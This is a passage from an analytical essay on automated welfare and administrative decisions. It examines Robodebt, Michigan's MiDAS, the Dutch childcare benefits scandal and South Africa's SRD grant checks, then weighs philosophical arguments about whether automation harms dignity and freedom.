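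The commission's account of the scheme's origins, which the court quotes at length, leaves little doubt that people made the important mistake. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, who had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", agreed to develop the idea and signed a document noting that it would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. It also falsely claimed that income would be assessed as before. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

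Because the parties settled, no court has tried the claim that officials knowingly broke the law. A clerk could have used the same unlawful method, dividing a year's income by 26, without any software, but automation made it practical to do this to more than 8,000 people a month. If caseworkers had needed to call each person's employer first, the department would have run short of staff long before it reached 433,000 people, and the caseworkers would have noticed that many of the debts did not exist.

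### Michigan: fraud inferred from silence

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut and also accused people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings, many without any action by staff. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, according to the plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter.

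Suppose a welder earns 6,500 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims 300 dollars a week for the remaining seven. Her earnings average 500 dollars a week over the quarter, so she appears to have hidden income in all seven weeks. The agency would ask for 2,100 dollars back. State law allowed a penalty of four times that amount for fraud, which would add 8,400 dollars before interest.

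MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had deliberately given false information, because fraud requires intent and wage records cannot show it. Claimants had ten days to reply, but the questionnaire often went to an online account they no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If they did not reply, the system recorded fraud. The agency then took their tax refunds and part of their wages, and some first learned of the accusation when the money disappeared.

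The agency later re-examined 22,427 automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. By the end of its review, it had examined 40,195 findings made by the software alone and reversed 85%. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims, and a claimant cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

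The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that staff prevented some errors, although their cases may have been different to begin with. Even so, their involvement was a poor safeguard, because nearly half of the accusations were still false. This fits the mixed evidence on human reviewers.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

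Of the four cases, this one comes closest to harm caused by automation itself. Legislators chose the harsh penalty, but only for people who lied on purpose. A human investigator who had to sign 40,000 accusations would probably have wondered why so few of the accused had replied, though human investigators can jump to conclusions too. Still, somebody decided that silence would count as an admission, and they could have decided otherwise with the same software.

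### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A discriminatory risk model explains only part of the Dutch scandal, which critics often describe as the work of a racist algorithm.

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their costs and income, and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores and could ask the parents for more documents. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority could have checked entitlement without using nationality. The regulator later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

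The score influenced who came under scrutiny, but it did not establish that a parent had done anything wrong. The amount she had to repay depended on an extremely strict reading of the law, not on the score.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The benefit covers 10,000 euros, and she must pay the remaining 2,000 herself. She can prove that she paid 1,600 of it but has lost the receipts for the last 400. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by one thirtieth, the share of the total cost she cannot prove, and she would have to repay about 333 euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule that the tax authority applied, she had no right to any benefit for that year and had to repay all 10,000 euros.

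Under the law, entitlement depended on whether the parent had used childcare and paid her share, but officials used missing receipts as a proxy and treated an incomplete file as if there had been no entitlement. They often did not tell parents which document was missing. Objections could take years, and the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

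Officials also caused harm in ways that did not involve the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. While investigating an agency in Eindhoven, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. They assumed that most clients of a suspect agency were cheating. If officials attributed a parent's debt to intent or gross negligence, the parent could not get an affordable repayment plan.

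In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, the tax authority for treating parents as groups, and the administrative courts for failing to protect the parents. Ministers had also been under pressure to act after a highly publicised fraud in 2013. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000.

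The law and the officials made the burden on parents ruinous, and the model made it more unequal. Without the model, parents whom officials selected in other ways, including the clients of suspect agencies, would still have owed the full amount over one missing receipt. If the model had been used under a proportionate law, non-Dutch parents would still have been discriminated against, because they would have been checked more than others, but few of them would have lost their homes as a result.

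### South Africa: when a deposit counts as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their livelihood in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about 23 US dollars, to people with incomes of R624 a month or less. According to the Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants' names against government databases, such as tax and student-aid records. It also asks their banks how much money they received that month. If the two sources disagree, SASSA goes by the bank's answer.

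The bank check is fully automated and counts every deposit, whatever it was for. In Daily Maverick, two lawyers for an organisation that joined the case to advise the court give the example of an unemployed woman who collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral. If seven of them send R100 each, the R700 puts her over the limit, although all of it will go to the undertaker. The same can happen with a loan, or with money she receives for a neighbour who has no bank account.

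A different fault is that the databases still list people as students or workers after they have left the course or the job. The government argued that applicants should keep their own records up to date. The judge, Leonard Twala, called this absurd because the databases belong to the government. Using a 2021 research report, the organisations that brought the case estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible applicants. AllAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that, when the case went to appeal, they cited a 33% error rate for the databases and said that 99% of applicants' appeals to the agency failed. These figures come from one side of the lawsuit. The judge accepted that the databases were unreliable but did not settle on an error rate.

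The application form had no place for additional evidence, and a rejected applicant could appeal only on the information she had already given. The woman with the funeral money therefore could not send the undertaker's invoice at either stage. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an appeal closed to new evidence. The government conceded in court that the procedure was too narrow.

#### Why the number of recipients fell

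In April 2022 the government introduced new regulations for the grant. These required people to apply online, gave the bank check priority, and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Approved applications fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The bank check alone does not explain this drop, because the number of applications also fell, from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million. The approval rate was therefore about 69% in both months.

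So the number of recipients fell because about half as many people applied, not because the refusal rate rose. Some people may not have been able to apply online, some may have realised they were over the new limit, and others may have given up for unrecorded reasons. The two groups of applicants also differed, so the bank check may still have refused many people who would have passed before. The figures cannot separate these effects. The government later raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit, and in March 2023 it approved 8.3 million of 14 million applications, or 59%.

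#### Bad data or a budget limit?

In January 2025, the Gauteng High Court ruled that both the bank check and the database checks were unconstitutional. It defined income as money a person receives regularly from work or investments, allowed new evidence on appeal, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. It also told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. But the judge accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, and he let SASSA keep asking applicants about gifts and other money, as long as it did not count all of it as income.

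His most serious finding was that the government had used the checks for an "ulterior purpose", which was to keep eligible people out and save money. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but budgeted for 10.5 million. Kelle Howson, a researcher at one of the organisations that brought the case, makes a similar argument in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). She says the treasury set the budget without basing it on the number of people in need, and that the department then had to find ways to stay within it.

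The treasury denies this and says that the bank check is the most reliable evidence of a person's means, and that without it nearly everyone who applied would get the grant. Purpose is also harder to prove than effect, and in places the judge seems to infer purpose from effect. His inference is strongest for the databases, because the government kept using them after it knew that they excluded eligible people. It is weaker for online applications, which began during a lockdown, when visiting an office carried a health risk.

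The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. AllAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports that the judges asked why people who cannot afford a telephone should have to apply online. A lawyer for SASSA replied that the system covers about 15 million people and that human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis".

He has a point about the monthly checks, since spending five minutes a month on each of 15 million people would take officials 1.25 million hours a month, the work of about 10,000 full-time staff. But the High Court did not order this. Software could go on checking applicants if it used the right definition of income, and officials could hear only those who disputed the result. Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two organisations, told the court that only new applicants would need the option of applying in person.

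The cost of a broader grant is uncertain. The treasury told the appeal court that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. According to AllAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces*, the government's mini-budget two months later put the total annual cost at up to R74 billion, compared with about R36 billion now, and estimated that three million to 13 million more people could qualify. The higher estimate assumes larger payments and a higher income limit, so the difference between the figures does not show how much the faulty checks save.

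South Africa may be unable to afford a grant for everybody who qualifies. Brickhill argued that the government should then change the eligibility rules openly. If ministers lowered the income limit to R500, voters could see whom they had excluded and argue about it, and an applicant could tell whether she qualified. When a woman is refused after a bank check because of her aunt's funeral, the refusal seems to be based on her income, and she has no reason to suspect that it may have helped to balance a budget.

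In late November 2026, the social development department was still waiting for the appeal court's ruling on the SRD grant before finalising a permanent income-support policy, according to AllAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people were receiving the grant, which the government had extended until March 2028.

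## Is a decision made without a human official dehumanising?

In Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa, people suffered because the decisions about them were wrong. Critics who call automated decisions dehumanising object even to correct ones. Weber used the same word as praise for an office that works "without regard for persons", so it matters exactly what the critics mean by it.

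The mother in the earlier example asks Australia's disability agency to pay for a carer two nights a week. Suppose software refuses, and the refusal is legally correct. She might still have three complaints, and the agency could fix any one of them without fixing the other two. She might complain that nobody listened, because no person read the four pages she wrote. She might complain that nobody considered her particular case, because the software looked up her son's age and diagnosis in a table and had no field for her bad back. Or she might complain that nobody can be held accountable, because the helpline tells her that the system made the decision and staff cannot change it.

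Better software could help most with the failure to consider her case. A language model, for instance, could take her bad back into account. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) points out that designers can build algorithms to use all the relevant information reasonably available, and that good human judgement also relies on generalisations. An official can also fail to consider her case, for example by refusing because "mothers usually manage".

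Software can address only part of an applicant's complaint that nobody listened. It could accept her letter, ask her questions and change the result, which is more than the South African grant system allowed. But she may also want to be understood by someone who knows what exhaustion is like. If a model writes that it is sorry to hear how tired she is, nobody feels sorry, and she may find the sentence more insulting than a plain refusal.

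Software can record its steps and print reasons, but it cannot be held accountable, because it cannot lose its job or owe anyone an apology. An agency can solve this by naming a person who must explain refusals and can reverse them, without having an official decide every case. The public does not seem to excuse agencies that blame the algorithm. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that citizens do not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. However, people who blame an agency may still find it hard to get an explanation from it.

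A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada shows that a system can answer some of these complaints but not others. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a model that would use the hearing transcript and written evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee who signs can be held accountable for the ruling, and if she also held the hearing, she has listened to the claimant. But reading the transcript of an hour-long hearing takes more than half an hour, so in five minutes she could hardly consider the case afresh.

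### Susienka: a duty to bear the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that handing life-altering decisions to AI injures dignity even if every decision is correct. She starts from what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are moral agents. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a human to "bear the moral weight" of it, by endorsing the judgement for that particular person while aware of what it will do to that person's life. In her view, AI cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. She thinks the duty is strongest for people in roles such as judge or doctor, but that citizens also owe it to one another.

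Suppose two patients are correctly refused an expensive treatment. A doctor who has studied the first patient's file and agrees with the refusal tells him in person and stays to answer his questions. The second patient gets a message generated by software. Susienka thinks the second patient has suffered a wrong that the first has not, even though both refusals were correct.

Her premise about AI is plausible for the systems agencies use now, but it is less clear that respect always requires a person to think about each case. A parliament can show respect for pensioners by passing a careful law that pays them all on time, even though nobody considers them individually. Susienka replies that treating everyone alike is not the same as recognising anyone. Her reply is persuasive for a prison sentence, but much less so for a parking fine.

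Officials often fail to bear this weight too. The tax officials with 18 minutes for each hardship request could hardly have thought much about what a fine would do to each person's life. Susienka could say that they neglected their duty, but then a right to a human decision would not be enough, because people would need an official with time to think. She is also doubtful about officials who merely supervise software, whom Karen Yeung calls "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame. Her argument is therefore a reason to have fewer, properly staffed human decisions rather than a signature on every decision. It also seems compatible with decision support, since a doctor can consult a model's analysis of a scan and still make her own judgement.

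Susienka is wrong to say that we learn nothing about an individual case from a probability. A patient who is told they have a 90% chance of recovery has learned something useful, even though the figure describes a group. She also says that her concerns apply mainly to predictive and generative AI and less to older rule-based systems, but a coded rule cannot bear moral weight either. If she did not limit her argument to high-stakes decisions, it would also count against every pension that a computer calculates.

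She also argues that people who hand over hard decisions damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility. Here she draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decline when citizens feel that their contribution does not matter. She adds that applying a law to a real person keeps people asking whether the law is right. She gives little direct evidence for this prediction about people's habits. It is more plausible for officials, who would stop seeing the cases, than for other citizens, most of whom never decided any.

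Susienka does not claim that dignity always comes first. If doctors wrongly refused treatment to ten patients in 1,000 and software to only five, keeping the doctors would mean wrongly refusing treatment to five more patients. She accepts that a society might reasonably choose the software, as long as it admits what it is giving up.

### Arendt: deciding together

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) bases its argument on three concepts from Hannah Arendt, a political thinker who fled Nazi Germany and wrote about totalitarianism and public life. Plurality means that people are equals but distinct individuals, each more than a list of characteristics. Natality is the human capacity to begin something new. Judgement means assessing a particular case by imagining how other people would see it, when no ready-made rule settles the matter.

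According to the article, all three come together when people meet as equals, exchange views and decide something jointly. It assumes that such meetings are valuable in themselves, that democracy needs citizens who are used to them, and that they can happen at work as well as in politics. Algorithms, by contrast, sort people into fixed categories, project past patterns into the future and pursue goals set in advance. The article warns that agencies may add one system after another, each harmless by itself, until few such meetings are left. It predicts that executives will keep theirs, while junior staff and people who depend on understaffed public services will lose out.

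In one of its examples, software that allocates cases replaces a team of officials' daily meeting. Suppose that at one of these meetings, three officials mention that they have each refused someone who missed a deadline while in hospital. They agree to phone people before refusing them, and ask their manager whether the deadline makes sense. Software that sends each file to the official with the shortest queue might distribute the work better, but without the meeting the three officials would never have compared their cases.

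This argument is more convincing about colleagues than about claimants. Someone who needs money and an official who can refuse it do not meet as equals, and an official working alone is not deciding jointly with anyone. Arendt herself warned that bureaucracy is "rule by nobody". The article suggests that a diverse group talking face to face may often judge better than one official, which supports case conferences and tribunals with several members more than it supports the ordinary caseworker. Even the assumption about workplaces is disputable, because Arendt separated political action from labour and work.

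Some of its claims about technology, made in 2021, are also out of date. It says that artificial intelligence works only within one domain and that there is no point in trying to convince an algorithm. Language models now deal with many subjects, and a good argument can change their output. They still have no authority to set a new goal. A model could propose abolishing the deadline, but the people who make the rules and answer for them would have to decide whether to do it.

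Software will not necessarily crowd out joint decisions either, since officials could use the time it saves to discuss difficult cases. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* accepts this and presents its arguments only as reasons that other considerations can outweigh.

### When personal treatment is worse

Huq doubts that people are treated with more dignity when a human decides. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge a person's failings within minutes, in front of others, and may dislike her. Personal attention does not guarantee dignified treatment, as shown by the Dutch officials who once judged students by their cars and their sewing.

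Impersonal treatment can also spare people from having to plead. Suppose a man loses his job and qualifies for help with his rent. In one town, he has to persuade an official that he deserves it. In another, the tax register shows that his wages have stopped, and the office pays him the next day. Nobody in the second town listened to him, but he didn't need to explain anything. Similarly, child benefit paid after a birth without an application probably demeans nobody.

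These examples show that not every automated decision is dehumanising, but they involve people who get what they need. Someone who is refused may have something to say that would change the decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also warn against defending machines by listing the faults of people. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Bad officials are a reason to look for an alternative, but the alternative may have different faults.

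Huq also rejects a general right to a human decision, a version of which exists in European data protection law. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", so that people could demand a better system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses his argument and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

Huq tests his view against the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that what matters is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case, since criminal trials also produce some wrong convictions. This is a poor answer to Taylor, because a wrongly convicted person can at least appeal.

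His practical objection is stronger. People with no case will also ask for human review, and wealthier and better-educated people may be the most likely to ask. Reviewers will then make new mistakes, as they did in some of the experiments on risk scores. These problems are a good reason to make review easy to request and to measure its results, but they do little to justify abolishing it.

Huq adds that people who hope an official will be lenient are hoping for mercy, which nobody has a right to. This point does not apply to Tomas, the joiner who asked for a hardship waiver, because the statute made his hardship relevant.

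### What citizens prefer

According to Shany (2023), advocates have justified new human rights with moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. Surveys can show whether the public would support a right to a human decision, but not that a decision made without an official wrongs anyone. Even if most people preferred male officials, women would not wrong the public by doing the job.

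Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, ran three studies between 2022 and 2024 with 3,249 people in Britain and the United States. In the British study, 1,462 people, about half of them on Universal Credit, rated 20 versions of an AI system that decides claims. The versions were up to three weeks faster than officials, who took four weeks, and produced up to 20% more false rejections. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

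When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as officials, the average answer was 45.4, a real but small preference for people, though answers varied widely. Participants who answered from their own perspective accepted about five percentage points more false rejections to get a decision one week sooner. In a representative American sample, the figure was 2.4 points. Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by 5.7 points on the scale in Britain and 5.9 in the United States. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a fundamental rejection among those affected, which is too strong for differences of this size.

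British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that relies on a general opinion poll could therefore misjudge what claimants want.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave only about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did. They also gave slightly less weight to errors, so they were not simply more afraid of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise. Being heard could be one of them, but the study did not test this. Telling some British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences, although an appeal described in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for a real one.

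These preferences also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a recruitment experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants were more critical of human decision-makers after thinking about AI, and less worried about discrimination by AI after thinking about recruiters who discriminate. Whether an applicant has been wronged cannot depend on the order of survey questions, so these preferences alone cannot settle it.

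Agencies still have a practical reason to take such preferences seriously. In the British study, people who disliked an AI system also tended to say introducing it would reduce their trust in the government. Someone who distrusts the benefits office may not apply for help she is entitled to.

### Where a person should decide

The case for a human decision-maker is weakest for awards that nobody disputes and for routine transactions such as renewing an identity card. It is stronger when the reasoning is simple but the result is severe, as when Kela's software refuses social assistance over missing bank statements. An official could phone the claimant before refusing and ask why the statements are missing.

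Susienka would give the most protection to decisions about liberty, health and relationships. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* adds cases where existing categories do not fit or the goal itself is open to debate, such as in social work. Susienka would also let people choose an AI judge, for instance because human judges had treated them unfairly. For many decisions, people could therefore be allowed to waive their right to a human decision.

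The argument is strongest when a decision has grave consequences, depends on what people say and requires someone to weigh their interests. Examples are detaining a patient against her will, refusing an exhausted mother a night carer, and taking a child away from his parents. In the last case, the parents alone should not be able to waive the right to a human decision, because the decision is also about the child.

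## Does automated administration make people less free?

A person can lose freedom even when her dignity is respected and no decision about her is wrong. In a hypothetical case, Marta receives 900 euros a month in income support and pays 600 euros in rent on the fifth. Every month, software scores each claimant from 0 to 100 for the risk of an overpayment. If the score is above 70, the agency holds the payment until an official checks the claimant's documents, which usually takes three weeks. The agency keeps the threshold and the factors in the score secret, and the supplier retrains the model every three months.

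Marta's payment has never been late, but a neighbour's stopped the month after he changed jobs, and he thinks the new job was the reason. A garden centre offers Marta six weeks' work. The rules allow it and she would be better off, but she turns it down. Whether the score has made her less free depends on what freedom means.

### Three conceptions of freedom

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty as being able to "act unobstructed by others", a definition that *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes before arguing for a different one. By Berlin's standard Marta is free, since nobody forbade her to take the job and her money came on time. If the agency withheld her payment, a strict defender of this view could still say that it had only denied her a benefit and had not stopped her from doing anything, but that reply is weak if the law entitles her to the money. Interference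 is clearer when an agency takes something away, as when the Australian government collected Robodebts from people's bank accounts. Automation can also reduce interference. If a register confirms Marta's income, no official needs to visit her flat and question her about it.

Positive liberty is the ability to direct one's own life. Laniuk (2020) argues in *Freedom in the Society of Control* that people judged by algorithms have it only if they can oversee what data others collect about them, understand how the data lead to decisions, and challenge decisions that seem unfair. Marta doesn't know which records go into her score, so she cannot tell whether the job would raise it. She can send in documents after a payment stops, but by then her rent is late. But the 900 euros allow her to finish a bookkeeping course, and Laniuk accepts that a government that distributes welfare can be said to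 provide positive liberty. If automation spares people a two-month wait for support, it may add more to their freedom than the score takes away.

Republican liberty is freedom from domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". The standard example is a slave whose kind master chooses never to interfere. The master could change his mind, so the slave will probably take care to keep him in a good mood. Pettit therefore thinks freedom requires a person's options to be open and also that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity. On this view, Marta may be unfree even in the months when her money arrives.

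### When is an agency's power arbitrary?

Pettit argues that a state agency such as a tax office can interfere with nearly everyone without dominating them, provided they control how it uses its power. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) sets out his conditions for leaving an official with discretion. People must be able to contest the official's decisions, and the state must punish abuse. The official must deserve trust by local standards. Citizens must have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and those laws must rest on reasons everyone can accept. If these conditions are met, Pettit considers a decision that goes against someone "tough luck".

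A power that people cannot contest is arbitrary even when the agency uses it well. Suppose Marta's agency employs careful people, and nearly all the payments it holds turn out to be too high. The agency could still lower the threshold from 70 to 50 next month, and Marta could not object because she would have no way of discovering the change.

A Polish article, *Robotic Officials and Freedom as Non-Domination* (2026), applies the republican idea to automated decisions in public administration. It warns of "algorithmic domination", a dependence caused by opacity, unequal power and limited opportunities to contest decisions. Marta's case has all these features. The criteria are secret, the agency holds years of her records, and no other office pays income support. A right of appeal would not be enough if the appeal only repeated the original check, as in the South African grant case. The argument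 is about what domination is and does not measure how many citizens change their behaviour because of it.

*Lecture I* (2024), on governing the "algorithmic city", rejects non-domination as the test of freedom. It argues that eliminating the possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and that non-domination combines liberty, equality and collective self-determination in a single value that explains less than the three do separately. It proposes instead a probabilistic version of negative liberty, in which the likelihood of interference matters.

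Suppose the agency wrongly holds 2% of payments each month, and every claimant faces the same risk, independent from month to month. Marta has about a 22% chance of having at least one payment wrongly held in a year. If a better model halves the monthly rate, her chance falls to about 11%, and on the probabilistic view she is freer. A republican would say she remains dominated as long as the agency can raise the rate again without anyone stopping it. A claimant with rent to pay may reasonably care more about the odds, but without some control over the agency she cannot count on them staying low.

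### Who dominates Marta?

Sparks and Jayaram start from the same theory as the Polish article but conclude that automation can make people freer. Pettit's definition of domination requires an agent who can interfere intentionally, and software has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone. Their argument sets aside highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will. Officials do have a will, and a police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" has some power over everyone he meets, because the standard is vague and the authorities often defer to his judgement. Pettit could defend such discretion as unavoidable, but Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation offers an alternative. Software would also pass what Pettit calls the "eyeball test", under which free people can look others in the eye without fear or deference, because people don't have to flatter a program that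 calculates their benefits.

One objection is that software carries out the will of the people who designed or ordered it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that this is still an improvement, because the designers set the criteria in advance and do not choose the result in each case. They quote Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, who thinks even a dominant group's rules reduce domination once they are public, because other people can then plan and no longer need to curry favour. Marta gets hardly any of this benefit because she cannot learn the criteria. She turns down a job instead of flattering an official.

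The designers of the system used in Marta's case have considerable discretion, but they work under a contract and the agency can overrule them. The agency more plausibly dominates Marta, because it sets the threshold, decides what happens after a flag and keeps the criteria secret, and she cannot call it to account. The legislature shares the responsibility if it permitted the secrecy or left her without an effective appeal. According to Sparks and Jayaram, automation can reduce domination if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and the system weighs only factors that everyone can accept. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality to select parents for checks would fail the last condition, whether or not it met the other two.

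If retraining the model happens to raise the scores of people who change jobs, nobody intended to interfere with them. Under Pettit's definition there may then be no domination, although Marta is just as badly off. Dorothea Gädeke's version of the theory, which Sparks and Jayaram discuss, could cover this. She imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman, but because he would be punished effectively for attacking a man, only women suffer what she calls "systemic domination". This domination comes from their weaker standing in society, whether or not a mugger ever appears. By the same reasoning, if a state scored everyone who claims a benefit but nobody who claims a tax deduction, although both groups made mistakes equally often, benefit claimants would have a lower standing, whoever ran the model.

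Sparks and Jayaram also admit that automation has a drawback, since people have a harder time blaming anyone for bad treatment. Citizens can blame an official who treats them badly, and the official may feel the blame. This gives citizens some influence over how officials apply the law, and may be part of what makes citizens and officials equals. System designers are further from the decision and can say, sometimes truthfully, that they could not foresee it. But blame alone is weak protection. As Sparks and Jayaram point out, spouses can usually blame each other, and marriage has a long history of domination.

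### Planning without knowing the consequences

Marta refused the job because she could not predict how it would affect her score. Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee the consequences of their choices. Someone who always orders the healthiest dish on a menu but is served a random one has many options, but she cannot use them to improve her health. The article is mainly about workers managed by software, though it also lists benefit recipients among those affected.

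Part of the problem is technical. Machine-learning systems adapt to data, which lets them handle new situations but also makes their results harder to predict. Explanations usually come after the decision. A driver may learn why a platform closed his account, but he needed to know beforehand what would close it, and the model may have changed by the time he reads the explanation.

The other part is social, because workers can learn a human manager's habits, notice her mood and ask colleagues about her. On a first shift with Amazon Flex, a courier returned about a dozen parcels to the depot rather than ring doorbells late at night. The courier expected some leniency as a beginner, but got an apparently automated email saying that the company expected every parcel to be delivered. Donoghue argues that even an unfair manager is easier to plan around, because workers know what she is like.

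The evidence comes mostly from interviews and reports by workers. In a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, which Donoghue cites, two-thirds had lost access to their accounts temporarily or permanently. A drivers' group helped run the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. The drivers are also independent contractors, while the employees Donoghue interviewed had unions and employment tribunals to protect them. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from that of weaker legal rights.

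The technical argument also applies to citizens whose payments depend on a secret, changing score. It may even be stronger for them, because a driver can sometimes try another platform. Marta would need 600 euros in savings to cover one held payment. If she can save 25 euros a month, that will take two years, and until then she has good reason to avoid anything that might raise her score.

The social argument applies less well here. Many claimants deal with whoever opens their file and have no regular official whose habits they could learn. An official can also be harder to predict than software. Tomas, the joiner who asked for a hardship waiver, could not have known how any particular tax official would judge his case.

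The argument does not apply to published coded rules. Donoghue gives the example of tax software, whose results anyone who knows the rules can predict. Since benefit law is public, Marta can also work out how much support she should get, even if she cannot be sure it will arrive before her rent is due.

### Decisions as switches

Laniuk compares automated decisions to switches that open or close access, an idea he takes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Deleuze describes a city, imagined by his colleague Félix Guattari, in which people use an electronic card to leave their home, street or neighbourhood. The card normally raises the barriers, but it may fail on a particular day or at certain hours. Deleuze emphasises the computer that tracks each person and controls the barriers.

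One automated refusal can lead to others. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged, also had trouble finding work for several years, because another woman with the same name and birthday had a criminal record. She got one record corrected, but Laniuk reports that many other databases had already copied the error. He also cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's example of a feedback loop. Police in Reading, Pennsylvania, used software that predicted crime from past records. Sending more officers to an area led to more recorded petty crime, which then justified more patrols. Marta's agency could create a similar loop if rent arrears raised her score, because holding her payment could put her in arrears.

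Laniuk says most of his examples involve private companies, and he argues from individual cases rather than from data on how common they are. One public-sector example is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, DC, who lost her job because software gave her a low score, although pupils and parents rated her highly. Neither school administrators nor education officials knew how the software had calculated the score.

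His claim that judging people by hidden rules is unprecedented seems wrong. The Dutch official who decided that a student with a car needed no grant had probably not announced that rule either. The comparison with switches also applies to decisions that help people. When an agency pays child benefit without an application, it removes a barrier for parents who might have missed the deadline or misunderstood the form.

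### Hayek's case for fixed rules

The economist Friedrich Hayek gives perhaps the best reason to think that automation could increase freedom. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argues that governments should act by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how the state will use its coercive powers and plan their lives accordingly. He compares these rules to signposts, rather than orders telling people which road to take. He also wants officials with coercive power to have as little discretion as possible.

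In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek writes that people have little to fear from general laws but much to fear from the administrators who carry out a majority's goals. He also argues that obeying a general rule is not obeying another person's will, because the lawmaker does not know the particular cases to which the rule will apply, and the judge has no choice about what follows from the rule and the facts (quoted in the blog post *quotation of the day 4617*, DBx, 2024).

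A published coded rule comes close to this ideal. Suppose Marta's agency dropped its risk score and held the next payment only if a claimant had not reported her income by the twentieth. Marta could take the garden centre job, report her wages on time and be sure of her rent. An official who disliked her could not stop her payment. She would also be freer by republican standards, as long as she could contest mistakes.

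The confidential risk score does not fit Hayek's defence nearly as well. The agency has not announced the criteria, and they change whenever the supplier retrains the model. Hayek's general rules do not aim at particular people, and he thought a government that could foresee whom its measures would affect could not be impartial. A fraud model is general in the mathematical sense that it applies the same calculation to everyone, but its purpose is to pick out particular people. A statute authorising its use would not satisfy Hayek either. He points out that if the law lets a board do as it pleases, everything the board does is legal but may still be arbitrary.

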